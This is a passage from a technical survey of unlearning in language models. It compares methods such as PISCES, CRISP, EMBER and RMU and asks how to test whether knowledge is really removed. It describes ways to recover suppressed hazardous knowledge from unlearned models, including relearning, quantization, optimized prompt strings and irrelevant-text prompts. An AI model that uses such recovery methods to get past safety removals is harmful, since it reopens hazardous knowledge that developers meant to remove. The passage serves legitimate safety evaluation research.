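| ELM | 15.0 / 21.2 | 53.9 / 71.1 | 89.3 / 98.2 | 99.3 / 98.0 | 85.4 / 103.1 |
| RMU | 21.8 / 8.3 | 77.2 / 86.7 | 92.3 / 99.3 | 99.4 / 98.7 | 79.4 / 93.2 |
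| PISCES | 14.3 / 7.7 | 84.1 / 87.6 | 97.2 / 99.4 | 98.8 / 99.3 | 51.5 / 65.4 |

On Llama, PISCES and RMU perform almost identically until relearning, which raises RMU's score to 93% and PISCES's to 65%. On Gemma, MEMIT resists relearning about as well as PISCES, but it also cuts the model's MMLU score by almost half and its coherence by half, so its low score after relearning may partly reflect general damage to the model. PISCES is the best of the five methods overall, but relearning still restores more than half of the original performance on both models.

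PISCES also takes little computation once a suitable SAE exists. Gur-Arieh and colleagues estimate that removing ten concepts from Gemma takes about 5 × 10¹⁴ arithmetic operations, compared with 2.8 × 10¹⁶ for RMU. The estimate leaves out training the SAE, which takes much more computation.

*CRISP* (Ashuach, Arad and colleagues, 2025) instead used SAE features as a training target. CRISP selects features that are much more active on the forget set than on the retain set, then fine-tunes a small set of added weights to suppress those features on the forget set. Other loss terms keep activations on harmless text near their original values. Llama's score on WMDP's biosecurity questions fell from 68.3% to 30.9%, while its score on ordinary biology fell only from 76.8% to 74.1%. RMU did worse on both, at 34.5% and 67.8%. The CRISP model also wrote more fluently about biology than the RMU model,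 though less fluently than the original. Ashuach and colleagues left open how well CRISP withstands attempts to extract the knowledge.

### Stating a fact and recognizing it

The PISCES results come from open-ended questions, which test whether a model can produce an answer. Suslik and colleagues also tested whether models could recognize the answer among four choices, and PISCES did far worse on that test. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on eight concepts.

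| Model | Open-ended, before → after PISCES | Four choices, before → after PISCES |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 62.0 → 6.5 | 74.2 → 60.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.5 → 5.3 | 86.2 → 51.5 |

Guessing scores 25% on four choices, so both models still knew a good deal about concepts they could hardly discuss.

Recognition is easier than recall because the model only has to rank the right answer above the other options. To state that Malfoy's father is Lucius, the model has to make "Lucius" more probable than any other continuation. Suppose an edit cuts the probability of "Lucius" from 90% to 0.1% and leaves three wrong names at 0.01% each. The model will almost never write "Lucius", but it still gives that name ten times the probability of any of the wrong ones. A multiple-choice question also supplies the name in the prompt, and the model can reply with just a letter. An edit that makes the model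 less likely to write Harry Potter words may do little to stop it from recognizing them in a question and choosing the right letter.

The test developers use to tune a method also affects its results. When Suslik and colleagues tuned CRISP for open-ended questions, Llama's multiple-choice score after editing was 61.0%, compared with 38.3% when they tuned it for multiple choice. For PISCES, the scores were 76.0% and 51.5%. Settings tuned for multiple choice also kept open-ended scores low, so recognition is the more demanding target. RMU was an exception, with similar multiple-choice scores under either kind of tuning.

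### Editing the token embeddings

PISCES, CRISP and RMU do not change the token embeddings, so any knowledge stored there remains. Suslik and colleagues developed EMBER to fill this gap. It finds the part of each embedding that represents a concept and subtracts it.

EMBER collects the tokens that occur in 300 sentences about the concept and 300 neutral ones, and puts their embeddings side by side in a matrix A. It then looks for two smaller matrices whose product is close to A:

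A ≈ ZY

Each column zᵢ of Z is a direction that several tokens may share, and the coefficient Y_{i,t} is the amount of that direction in token t. Suslik and colleagues used 100 directions for Gemma and 200 for Llama. They alternated between solving for Z and solving for Y, holding the other fixed. Each time they updated Y, they kept only the largest 1% of the coefficients for each direction and set the rest to zero. This makes the directions easier to interpret because each one is tied to a small group of tokens.

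They kept a direction as a candidate if its average coefficient, ignoring sign, was more than twice as large on tokens found only in the concept sentences as on tokens found only in the neutral ones. A language model then checked whether the candidate's tokens really belonged to the concept. For Harry Potter only one direction passed, with tokens such as "Hogwarts", "Dumbledore", "Voldemort" and "Hermione". EMBER edits each affected embedding e_t as follows, where the sum runs over the concept's directions:

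e_t ← e_t − δ Σᵢ Y_{i,t} zᵢ

Setting δ = 1 removes exactly the share that the factorization assigned to the concept. Larger values subtract more than that share and usually worked better, with most of the gain coming by about δ = 50.

The edit affected at most 174 tokens for any concept. After Suslik and colleagues removed Harry Potter from Gemma with EMBER and a matching MLP edit, the model could still describe Prince Harry, but it requested more context when asked for the main character in Harry Potter. Removing a concept sometimes disrupted responses to other prompts involving closely related words. With Valentine's Day removed, Llama could describe the scent of a rose, but it got stuck in a repetitive loop when asked for a romantic film.

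EMBER alone reduced Llama's multiple-choice accuracy from 84.4% to 45.8%, averaged over 18 concepts. As controls, Suslik and colleagues replaced the same embeddings with the average embedding of the whole vocabulary, which reduced accuracy only to 69.6%, or added random noise, which left it at 76.9%. They take these results as evidence that the direction of the edit matters. But the average embedding contains nothing specific to the original token, so the first control also suggests that EMBER does more than delete the information in the embedding. Part of its effect probably comes from subtracting too much, which pushes the model away from the concept.

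EMBER works best when combined with an MLP edit. Suslik and colleagues paired it with RMU, CRISP and their own method, SNMF, which factorizes MLP activations in a similar way and removes the resulting directions from the MLP weights. The table shows multiple-choice accuracy over the 18 concepts, with accuracy on related topics in the last column.

| Method | Llama, before → after relearning | Gemma, before → after relearning | Related topics, Llama / Gemma |
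|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 22.8 → 70 | 43.4 → 56 | 78.0 / 72.4 |
| RMU + EMBER | 22.2 → 47 | 29.9 → 47 | 81.6 / 80.8 |
| CRISP | 36.9 → 76 | 32.9 → 55 | 76.6 / 70.9 |
| CRISP + EMBER | 26.9 → 52 | 29.2 → 42 | 79.2 / 82.0 |
| SNMF + EMBER | 29.1 → 35 | 37.7 → 44 | 76.4 / 77.8 |
| Unedited model | 84.4 | 73.3 | 92.4 / 89.2 |

RMU alone reduced Llama's accuracy to the level of guessing, but relearning raised it back to 70%, so the removal was incomplete. When RMU was combined with SNMF and EMBER, relearning raised accuracy to only 35%, ten points above guessing. This combination also lowered Llama's accuracy on related topics, by 16 points on multiple-choice questions and from 79.3% to 56.1% on open-ended ones. On Gemma, it did slightly worse than CRISP with EMBER.

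EMBER also has gaps. Suslik and colleagues took the concept's tokens from English text, so the edit would not suppress the concept when it is expressed in another language's tokens. They also left the unembedding matrix unedited, because even small changes to it badly damaged the model's writing.

### Does finding the right weights make removal deeper?

CRISP and PISCES both use SAE features, but CRISP fine-tunes the model after selecting them. On Llama, CRISP allowed even more relearning than RMU, so selecting precise features does not guarantee that the removed knowledge will be hard to relearn. However, comparing complete methods cannot show whether the location of an edit matters, because the methods also differ in how they change the weights.

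In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) built models in which they knew in advance which weights would store particular knowledge. They taught two OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion weights, the personal details of 1,200 invented people in six groups. Text about each group could change only a randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights, assigned to that group. They then used different methods to make the models unlearn people from three of the groups. They scored each method by the probability that it had changed a randomly chosen weight assigned to those three groups more than a randomly chosen weight outside that set. A method whose changes were unrelated to where the knowledge was stored would score 0.5.

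No existing method Boglioni and colleagues tried did much better than chance when unlearning email addresses from the smaller model. SimNPO scored highest at 0.515, although its outputs suggested excellent forgetting, and AlphaEdit was also close to chance. They then restricted gradient difference, a crude method that tends to wreck models, to the weights that actually stored the addresses. The model forgot the addresses, kept other people's details and lost only a moderate amount of general ability. After further training on other people's details, it also leaked fewer of the forgotten addresses than models unlearned with any other method.

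This is good evidence that location can matter. But for numerical details such as phone numbers, SimNPO, which does not use the location, resisted the further training as well as the informed method did. The two methods also use different losses, so location may not explain the whole gap on email addresses. Ordinary training also does not confine a fact to a known 5% of the weights, unless developers set weights aside for it during pretraining.

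Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, made a more controlled comparison in ordinary models. They changed the sports that a model associated with 16 or 64 athletes, varying how they chose the weights to train while keeping the loss and the number of trainable weights the same. Causal tracing favors parts of the model that strongly affect the output, but many of these only extract a fact that earlier layers have already looked up. To find the lookup layers, Guo and colleagues trained probes to read an athlete's sport from each layer's activations, and chose the MLP layers where the probes' accuracy rose sharply.

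They then retrained each model on the true sports of half the athletes and tested it on the other half. Up to 63% of the lost knowledge returned after edits guided by causal tracing, compared with about 20% after edits to the lookup layers. Probes also recovered more after the causal-tracing edits, identifying the original sport from early layers with almost perfect accuracy. Edits to the lookup layers carried over much better to multiple-choice questions. These differences may help explain the weak results of MEMIT and AlphaEdit, which use causal tracing to choose layers. However, the relearning evidence is narrow, because the facts in the other tasks were either too easy or too hard to relearn under every method.

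For whole concepts, the search also depends on whether the decomposition contains the concept. Gemma's SAEs had no feature specific to uranium, only broader ones for nuclear matters, and after PISCES the model kept 37% of its original accuracy on uranium. For golf, where all nine features matched the concept, it kept 4%. Across the eleven concepts, accuracy after the edit tended to be lower when the features matched the concept better (a correlation of −0.72).

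EMBER can also fail when its decomposition is changed. Suslik and colleagues replaced its factorization with SAEs trained on Llama's embeddings and found three or four features each for Harry Potter and baseball, but subtracting them at any strength left the model's accuracy unchanged. The SAE directions captured only part of what made each token specific to the concept. With the original factorization, Llama's accuracy in a test on eight concepts was 28% when EMBER used 200 directions and 54% when it used 400.

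However, good features did not protect against relearning. Gemma's accuracy on golf rose from 4% to 77% of its original level, while its accuracy on uranium rose only from 37% to 42%. With only eleven concepts, this could be chance, but it fits the idea that PISCES can suppress a concept in the MLP vectors while leaving knowledge of it elsewhere. Adding EMBER to PISCES reduced Llama's multiple-choice accuracy from 51.5% to 33.5%, so much of what the model could still recognize depended on its embeddings.

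## Testing whether the knowledge is gone

PISCES looked excellent on open-ended questions, mediocre on multiple choice and poor after relearning. To decide whether a method like this has removed knowledge or only suppressed it, testers need a definition of removal that doesn't depend on how they ask the question.

### Removal as zero information

Deeb and Roger turn their thought experiment about 1948 and 1949 into such a definition. Let θ be the weights after ordinary training, U the unlearning procedure, and Y the correct answer to a question, treated as something that could have turned out differently. Unlearning has fully removed the answer if and only if

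I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Here I is mutual information, the amount by which seeing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

I(U(θ); Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | U(θ))

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the answer before examining the weights, and H(Y | U(θ)) is the uncertainty left after studying them as thoroughly as possible. If the WHO was equally likely to have begun in 1948 or 1949, H(Y) is one bit. After true removal, someone with the weights and unlimited computing power would still have one bit of uncertainty. A model that always picks the wrong year, 1949, still contains the full bit of information, because anyone who knows that it avoids the right answer can infer 1948.

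Nobody can calculate this quantity for a real model, because that would require training models in worlds where the WHO began in different years. Testers can only try to recover the answer from the model without supplying it themselves. Recovering it shows that the information is still in the weights, but failing to recover it is much weaker evidence that the information is gone.

### Retraining on some facts and testing others

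Deeb and Roger's test starts with a set of independent facts, meaning that someone who knew all but one of them could not realistically guess the last. They split the facts at random into two groups, T and V, and unlearn both. They then fine-tune the unlearned model on the correct answers in T, a step they call retraining on T (RTT), and measure its accuracy on V.

Suppose T contains the years in which Juan Carlos I became King of Spain and Pac-Man came out, and V contains the founding of the WHO. If unlearning taught the model a general habit of withholding dates, training on T should break the habit, and "1948" should come back even though nobody supplied it. If the weights no longer contain the year, knowing about Pac-Man will not help. A good unlearning method is therefore one that keeps accuracy on V low against the best available attack:

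U* = argmin over U of max over attacks of E[accuracy on V]

The attacker may use the unlearned weights and the facts in T, and E is the average over random splits.

Deeb and Roger ran the test mainly on Llama 3 8B, with four datasets:

- Years contains major events of the 20th century and their dates.
- MMLU supplies academic questions, which they grouped into ten categories with little overlap. Four categories formed T, one formed V, and the other five served as the retain set.
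- WMDP-Deduped is a filtered version of the WMDP questions on biosecurity and cybersecurity.
- Random Birthdays pairs invented names with random years of birth. The model could not have met these in pretraining, so Deeb and Roger first taught them to it by fine-tuning.

Deeb and Roger unlearned the facts as ordinary sentences but retrained and tested with multiple-choice questions, so that a method could not pass by suppressing the facts in only one format. Each test used 628 questions for retraining (T) and 157 for evaluation (V). They tried gradient difference, RMU and training on random incorrect answers, and set each method's strength so that accuracy on the retain set fell by no more than 5%.

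They report the results as a recovery rate:

recovery rate = (unlearned model's accuracy on V after RTT) / (original model's accuracy on V after RTT)

In a hypothetical example, if the unlearned model reaches 62% accuracy and the original reaches 70%, the recovery rate is 62/70, or 89%. This ratio counts lucky guesses as recovered knowledge. On four-option questions, a model that recovered nothing would still score about 25%, for a recovery rate of 36%. Subtracting 25 points from both scores gives 37/45, so the unlearned model recovered 82% of the original's above-chance accuracy.

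For facts learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method. The need to protect other knowledge does not explain this high rate. When Deeb and Roger applied RMU so strongly that accuracy on the retain set fell to 25%, retraining still recovered most of the model's knowledge of the Years facts. It often did so even when they dropped the retain loss.

On the invented birthdays, RMU still had a high recovery rate, but gradient difference and random incorrect answers were both below 35%. If the original model scored close to 100% on these questions, guessing alone would produce a rate of about 25%, so little of the knowledge came back after those two methods. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning changes a model superficially and is easier to reverse than pretraining. They tested only one dataset of this kind, but benchmarks such as TOFU also teach the material by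 fine-tuning, so they may make unlearning look more thorough than it would be on pretrained knowledge.

They also checked that the test can find knowledge known to be present. They taught a model birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn some of them by training only the second half, which left the layers that had learned the birthdays unchanged. The retain set was other people's birthdays, which pushed the model to hide particular people's dates instead of all dates. Accuracy on the forgotten birthdays fell from 98% to 35%, and RTT quickly raised it to 83%.

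A low recovery rate is weaker evidence, because if a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, retraining on T might expose only the facts in T. The test also works only for facts that can be learned separately, so it can't be used for skills such as programming, where learning one part helps with the rest.

### Does the test teach the answers?

Fine-tuning can teach a model knowledge as well as reveal what it already has. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) argues that many tests do some of both, so a model that afterwards answers questions about the removed knowledge well hasn't been shown to have kept it.

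Feng and colleagues demonstrated the problem with Phi-1.5, a small model released before TOFU existed. They turned TOFU's material on invented authors into 2,000 multiple-choice questions and fine-tuned the model on 100, 200 or 500 of them. Its accuracy on the remaining questions rose significantly, although these concerned other authors, whom the model had never been trained on. Feng and colleagues attribute the rise to spurious correlations in the benchmark. For example, correct answers written by the same process may share a style that wrong ones lack. The same effect could explain why an unlearned model fine-tuned on some TOFU authors seems to remember others.

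Using independent facts directly answers this objection, and Deeb and Roger checked that the birthdays were independent. They ran RTT on a model that had never learned any of the birthdays, and it reached at most 31.2% accuracy on V. Guessing would give 25%, but 31.2% was their best result, and they put the sampling error at up to 5.5 points. Retraining on T therefore taught the model little or nothing about V. This makes the birthday results the most trustworthy in the study, including RMU's high recovery rate and the 83% in the experiment with separate layers.

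The 88% figure comes from the other three datasets, which have no such control because pretraining had already exposed Llama 3 to the facts. Deeb and Roger could only reduce the overlap between questions. For WMDP-Deduped, they discarded near-duplicates and questions that tested a shared skill, which left 785 of 3,260. The fictitious writers in TOFU also looked unrelated, so some pattern may remain in these datasets too. Such a pattern could inflate the recovery rate, but to account for most of that rate it would have to be strong and present in historical dates, academic subjects and security questions alike.

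Small flaws in a dataset can change a test's outcome. In an early version of Random Birthdays, a few names accidentally appeared more than once with different dates, and RTT recovered the information after every unlearning method. A reviewer's question led Deeb and Roger to remove the duplicates, and RTT then no longer recovered most of the information after gradient difference or random incorrect answers.

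Feng and colleagues extend their objection to prompts. Some tests use an algorithm to search for a string of tokens that makes an unlearned model answer correctly when placed before a question. In one earlier test, a string of 100 tokens raised accuracy on WMDP's biology questions to nearly 55%. With a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, such a string can carry

100 × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 1,500 bits

Specifying one of four options takes two bits, so the correct answers to 55% of 1,300 questions take about 1,430 bits. The string is therefore long enough to encode them.

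This doesn't mean that the string contains the answers. The search used fewer than ten questions, which gives the string no obvious source for the answers to the other 1,290. They could have come from the original model, since the search also compares the unlearned model's activations with the original's. Feng and colleagues tested something similar by overfitting a copy of a small Llama model to the biology questions, then using seven questions to search for a string on that copy. The string raised the accuracy of the ordinary model, without the extra training, from 39.9% to 53.8%. They read this as the string injecting knowledge, though it may partly have helped the model use what it already knew.

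The same tests also give different results depending on how the tester reads the answer. With an optimized string, an unlearned model scored 53.9% when Feng and colleagues took the most probable letter from A to D, but 26.3% when it had to write the answer out. Fine-tuning restored accuracy when they compared letters, but much less when they compared the probabilities of the full answer texts, especially in models unlearned with NPO.

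In another test, Feng and colleagues measured how short a prompt could be and still produce the right answer. When the model had to write the answer, prompts tended to succeed more often after NPO than before any unlearning. NPO presumably hadn't taught the model any biology, so the test was measuring something other than knowledge. They recommend that testers report results in several formats and state how much information their attack could have added.

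### Rounding the weights

Some tests avoid the problem because they add nothing about the answers. Suppose f is any fixed operation on the unlearned weights that was chosen without using the answer. A standard result called the data processing inequality then gives

I(f(U(θ)); Y) ≤ I(U(θ); Y)

The operation used to test for the knowledge can destroy information about the answer or make it easier to see, but it can't create any. So if the knowledge reappears afterwards, it was still in the weights after the removal.

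Rounding is one such operation. Companies often store a model's weights at lower precision, which is called quantization, so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. In its simplest form, with N bits per weight, each weight w in a group becomes

Q(w) = Δ · round(w/Δ), with Δ = max|w| / 2^(N−1)

Suppose the largest weight in a group is 0.8 and unlearning has changed another weight from 0.234 to 0.226. With four bits, the rounding step Δ is 0.1, and both values round to 0.2, so the change disappears. With eight bits, Δ is 0.00625. The original weight rounds to 0.23125 and the unlearned one to 0.225, so part of the change survives.

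In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) measured how much unlearned knowledge returns when a model's weights are rounded to four bits. They tested gradient ascent and NPO, with and without a retain term that protects other knowledge, on MUSE, a benchmark that uses BBC news articles and the Harry Potter novels. Models unlearned with a retain term kept an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83% after rounding. For gradient ascent with a KL retain term on the novels, the figure rose from 13% to about 89%.

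They attribute this to how little unlearning changes the weights. Developers use a retain term and small training steps to protect the model's other abilities. The learning rates in the TOFU and MUSE benchmarks peak at 10⁻⁵, compared with 3 × 10⁻⁴ for the training of Llama 3 8B. After rounding, many weights in the unlearned model are the same as in a rounded copy of the original, which still has the knowledge.

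Few results in this field are as clear as knowledge returning after plain rounding, since rounding involves no questions, answers or further training. Some advanced versions of quantization adjust the rounding using sample text, which could in principle add information. Passing the test is much weaker evidence that the knowledge is gone, because any large enough change to the weights will survive rounding, whether or not it removed anything. The remedy that Zhang, Wang and colleagues propose relies on such large changes. It uses a higher learning rate but updates only the parts of the model most involved in the forget set. This reduces the recovery, but they found it very sensitive to its settings.

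### Rewording the question

A reworded question also gives the model no information about the answer, as long as the new wording contains no hints. Testers usually score unlearning with the same phrasings used in training, and a model can learn to suppress its answers to only those phrasings.

Testing an unlearned model only on the phrasings used in training can be misleading. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) examined unlearned models that appeared to match a retrained model on those phrasings. On new paraphrases, their loss on the facts they were meant to forget was on average 2.82 lower than that of a model that had never learned them. Since the loss is a negative logarithm, this means the unlearned models gave the facts about 17 times the probability. Between 77% and 87% of the models produced by gradient ascent, NPO and a related method failed the paraphrase test. Methods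 that changed the weights directly made models forget the facts across phrasings, but also damaged knowledge the models were supposed to keep.

A broader set of questions can also expose damage to knowledge the model was meant to keep. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026), switching from an existing set of test questions to a broader one made every method look worse, because the models answered more questions about the forgotten topic and fewer about the topics they should have kept.

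Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, tested eight methods for unlearning hazardous knowledge by changing WMDP's biology questions in ways such as rephrasing them, translating them and adding irrelevant text. For most of the methods, the changes recovered little of the lost accuracy. The exception was ELM, where accuracy rose from about 30% on the original questions to 57.3% with one kind of irrelevant text. The model scored 66.5% before unlearning. The added text had nothing to do with biology, so the ELM model must still have held much of the knowledge.

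The methods that resisted rewording did not necessarily remove more knowledge. Four of them, including gradient difference, also lowered the models' scores on general questions, so some of their resistance may come from broader damage. RMU was among the methods that resisted rewording and preserved general ability, but retraining on T recovered most of the knowledge it had hidden.

Rewording a question does not always expose remaining knowledge. Yu and colleagues tested unlearned models as agents, asking for the same personal details in a standard phrasing and in one paraphrase. On Mistral, where the agents ran most reliably, the paraphrase slightly reduced leakage for every method. But one paraphrase is a weak test, because an attacker can try many.

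### Drawing many answers

Most benchmarks check a single answer produced by greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. Deployed chatbots usually choose tokens at random according to their probabilities, so repeating a question can produce different answers. If an unlearned model gives "1948" a probability of 1%, greedy decoding will never produce it, but a user who asks often enough will probably see it.

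Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, measure this risk. They draw k answers to a question, give each a score S between 0 and 1 for how much of the forgotten answer it reveals, and take the expected value of the highest score:

leak@k = E[ max(S₁, …, S_k) ]

If each answer either reveals the fact or doesn't, and does so with probability p, this becomes

leak@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 1%, the chance of at least one leak is 47% in 64 answers and 72% in 128. To estimate it, a tester can draw n answers, where n is larger than k, and count the number c that leak. The share of all possible groups of k answers that contain at least one leak is then

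1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of n. This varies less than the result from a single batch of k.

Reisizadeh and colleagues tested existing unlearning methods on TOFU, MUSE and WMDP, and almost all of them leaked more as k, the number of sampled answers, grew. This is partly because an answer often depends on its first token. Greedy decoding may consistently avoid the token that starts the leaked answer, but once random sampling picks it, the model completes the rest with high confidence. The methods ranked mostly the same as under greedy decoding, so single answers may still be useful for comparing methods even though they understate the leakage.

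Drawing more answers gives the model more guesses, and the scorer uses the answer key to pick the best one, so a correct answer may be a lucky guess. If a model has no information about when the WHO was founded and guesses evenly among 20 plausible years, it has a 96% chance of giving the right one, 1948, at least once in 64 attempts. An example from Reisizadeh and colleagues shows this risk. The question asks which new bus route replaced route 666 to Hel in Poland, and the answer is 669. Models unlearned with gradient difference and NPO gave the right number in the most revealing of 64 answers, but so did a model retrained without the article. A high leak@k is therefore evidence of retained knowledge only if it exceeds the score of a retrained model at the same k.

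Reisizadeh and colleagues also propose a remedy called RULE. In each training round, it samples answers from the current model and adds the most revealing ones to the forget set. On TOFU, the resulting model leaked almost nothing in 128 attempts. Under the mutual-information definition, though, a model may still reveal the right answer by always avoiding it.

### Reading probabilities and activations

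Testers with enough access can read a model's logits instead of sampling its answers. Logits are the scores that determine the probability of each possible next token. Testers could find, for instance, that a model that refuses to choose between A, B, C and D still scores the correct letter highest of the four.

Jang and colleagues looked for this effect and found little of it. Accuracy based on the logits for the four letters closely tracked accuracy based on the letters the models wrote. The comparison is still worth making because a model may not reply with a valid letter. Only about 40% of the RMU model's replies were valid letters, and about 40% of those were correct. Jang and colleagues scored each invalid reply as 25%, the accuracy of a random guess, which brought the overall score down to around 30%. Scoring only the valid replies would have suggested that the model knew more.

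Yu and colleagues detected much more remaining knowledge from probabilities by comparing complete answers instead of option letters. They gave each model four possible values for a personal detail, such as four dates of birth, and checked which one it assigned the highest probability. On Llama, models unlearned with NPO or trained to say "I don't know" still ranked the true value first 95% of the time. Even models unlearned with gradient ascent and gradient difference, which could barely state the details, ranked it first 59% and 61% of the time. A model trained without the data scored 11%, well below the 25% expected from guessing, so the wrong options must have been more plausible than the right ones to a model without the facts. That model's score is therefore a better baseline than chance.

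Probes look one step further back, at the activations. The activations on a prompt depend only on the weights and the prompt, so the data processing inequality applies again. If a is the model's activations on a prompt that doesn't give away the answer, then

I(a; Y) ≤ I(U(θ); Y)

If a probe can read the right answer from a model's activations on questions the probe was not trained on, the weights contain the answer. A failed probe doesn't show that the knowledge is gone, because the model may not have retrieved the fact on that prompt, or may represent it in a form that a linear classifier can't read.

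When Jang and colleagues tested an ELM model on the original questions, probes did poorly at every layer. With the irrelevant text added, probes could read the answers from the activations, even though the weights had not changed. Probes recovered nothing useful from the team's RMU model with either prompt, though jailbreaks can still extract knowledge from such models.

*Association Restoration Test* (2026), which concerns classifiers trained to forget a whole category, points out that a probe can read a property from a model's internal features even when the model's own output layer cannot use it. In a language model, such information would still count as unremoved under Deeb and Roger's definition, but it might be of little use to someone who can only ask questions.

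Testers can also compare the activations of an unlearned model with those of a retrained one. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) found, across several methods and datasets, that models which seemed to have forgotten often differed more internally from retrained models than retrained models differ from one another. Those models also relearned the information faster. The comparison needs a retrained model, so nobody can run it on knowledge that a large model learned in pretraining.

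### Testing unlearned models as agents

The tests so far ask a model a question and examine its answer or its internals. An agent produces much more text than its final answer, and any of that text may contain the information. For K-Bench, Yu and colleagues gave their models tools for searching Wikipedia, looking up personal records and checking details. They counted a forgotten detail as leaked if it appeared in any of six places: the agent's written reasoning, its instructions to the tools, those instructions together with what the tools returned, the search results, the final answer, and a summary they requested afterwards.

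Checking the summary as well as the final answer revealed many more leaks, even before unlearning. When the details were in Llama's weights, 15% of questions produced a leak in the final answer, while 68% produced one in the answer or the summary.

Yu and colleagues tried thirteen unlearning methods on Llama with the details stored in the weights. In the table, the leak score is the average share of each detail that appeared in the most revealing of the six places. A run failed if the agent did not complete its task properly. The untreated model has two figures because the details were added to the weights in two ways.

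| Method | What it changes | Leak score | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | – | 0.75–0.77 | 45–46% |
| ECO | the question, before the model processes it | 0.09 | 38% |
| O3 | added weights, switched off for forgotten people | 0.00 | 34% |
| StaR | the agent's written reasoning | 0.62 | 43% |
| LEACE | activations | 0.77 | 46% |
| RepE | activations | 0.75 | 28% |
| MLP-probe | activations | 0.00 | 100% |
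| R-LACE | activations | 0.02 | 100% |
| Cha, a version of LoKU | added weights | 0.35 | 46% |
| Gradient ascent | weights | 0.00 | 100% |
| Gradient difference | weights | 0.00 | 94% |
| NPO | weights | 0.39 | 31% |
| NPO with a KL retain term | weights | 0.59 | 45% |
| "I don't know" training | weights | 0.07 | 98% |
| Trained without the data | – | 0.07 | 63% |

Most of the low leak scores come from agents that had stopped working. The model trained to say "I don't know" had the same leak score as the retrained model, but 98% of its runs failed, and it could still pick out the true details when given four options. The Cha method did not make the agent less stable, but it also suppressed details about people the agent was supposed to remember. LEACE changed nothing because the direction it looks for in the activations was too weak for it to act on. The failure rates should be read with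 some caution, since even the retrained agent failed in 63% of its runs.

ECO and O3 were the only methods that stopped the leaks while leaving the agent and its other knowledge intact, but neither removes any knowledge. ECO scrambles the person's name when a question concerns someone on the forget list. O3 switches off the added weights that hold the details. Both methods depend on detecting which questions are relevant, and Yu and colleagues supplied that information. When they made O3's detector no better than chance, details leaked on 35% of questions.

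The other experiments placed the details in the agent's prompt, a searchable collection of texts, or a database, where changing the model's weights can't remove them. Standard tests of the weights correctly found no sign of the details, but the untreated Llama agent revealed them on 22% to 86% of questions. A company that checked only the model could therefore appear to have honored a deletion request while its product still disclosed the data.

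Filtering the agent's text did not solve this either. When the details were in a database, StaR cut leaks in Llama's final answers from 83% to 46%, but the share of questions with a leak somewhere stayed at about 86% because the database output still contained the detail. With realistic birth dates from another benchmark, StaR cut leaks in the answer from 99% to 1%, but the date still appeared in the tool's output 99% of the time. A user who reads only the answer would rarely see the date, but someone who reads a log of the agent's work usually would.

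K-Bench probably understates what a determined attacker could extract, because Yu and colleagues used a fixed list of questions and never followed up on a partial answer. Its scoring also accepts some answers that a privacy regulator would reject. When ECO scrambled a name and the agent had to look up a record, most replies gave a different person's real details from the benchmark's records. These replies counted as successful forgetting, even when the other person was also on the forget list.

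## Why removed knowledge returns

Retraining a model on some of the facts it was made to forget often brings back the others. Fine-tuning it on harmless, loosely related text that contains none of the forgotten facts can also bring them back, as Hu, Fu and colleagues showed in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024).

In one test, researchers used gradient ascent to make Phi-1.5 forget ten of TOFU's invented authors. They then fine-tuned the model on text about these authors, leaving out every mention of one chosen book by each. Before this fine-tuning, the unlearned model made up a title when asked for one author's famous books. After fine-tuning on text about another of the author's books, it correctly named the withheld one, "Le Petit Sultan". This kind of recovery succeeded more than 70% of the time after light unlearning, and less often after longer unlearning. Similarly, Harry Potter excerpts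 that never mentioned Hermione Granger restored the model's ability to produce her name.

For hazardous knowledge, the relearning text was general material based on public articles. GPT-4 rated the original Zephyr-7B's answers 5.92 out of 10. The rating fell to 1.67 after gradient ascent and rose to 5.2 after relearning. This is weaker evidence than the book titles, because gradient ascent also damages a model's ability to write, and some of the rise may come from repairing that damage.

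A toy experiment by Hu and colleagues helps explain the effect. They had a model memorise lists of first names in which "Anthony Mark" appeared several times, then made it unlearn them. When they fine-tuned it on lists that stopped at "Anthony", it began producing "Mark" again too. After 17 steps, the model produced the pair in 100% of tests with seven repetitions in the original lists, 23% with three, and 0% with one. Unlearning had made both names less likely but had not removed the link between them.

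The effect also occurs outside language models. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) studies it in models of knowledge graphs and describes similar findings for image classifiers and image generators.

The arithmetic of a single training step shows how this is possible. If L_r is the loss on the harmless text and L_f the loss on the forgotten text, a small step that lowers L_r changes L_f by about

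ΔL_f ≈ −η ∇L_f · ∇L_r

When the gradients for the harmless text and the forgotten text point partly the same way, training on the harmless text also makes the forgotten text more likely. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) develops this account more fully, but only for knowledge that a model acquired through fine-tuning. We still need to explain why the gradients line up so well and why so few training steps are enough to bring the knowledge back.

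### Sharp regions of the loss

One explanation is that unlearning leaves the weights in a place where the forget loss changes steeply nearby, so that a small movement undoes the work. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, plotted the loss around a model unlearned with NPO and found such a sharp region. Their remedy is sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which other researchers had developed to help models generalize. Ordinary unlearning lowers the forget loss ℓ_f at the current weights θ. SAM lowers the worst value within a distance ρ of them:

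min over θ of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of ℓ_f(θ + δ) ] + λ ℓ_r(θ)

where ℓ_r is the retain loss. Each step has two parts. The algorithm first finds the small change in the weights that would do most to bring the knowledge back, which is approximately

δ* = ρ ∇ℓ_f / ‖∇ℓ_f‖

It then updates θ using the gradient at θ + δ*. This is roughly the same as minimizing ℓ_f + ρ‖∇ℓ_f‖, so training favors parameter values where the forget loss is both low and flat.

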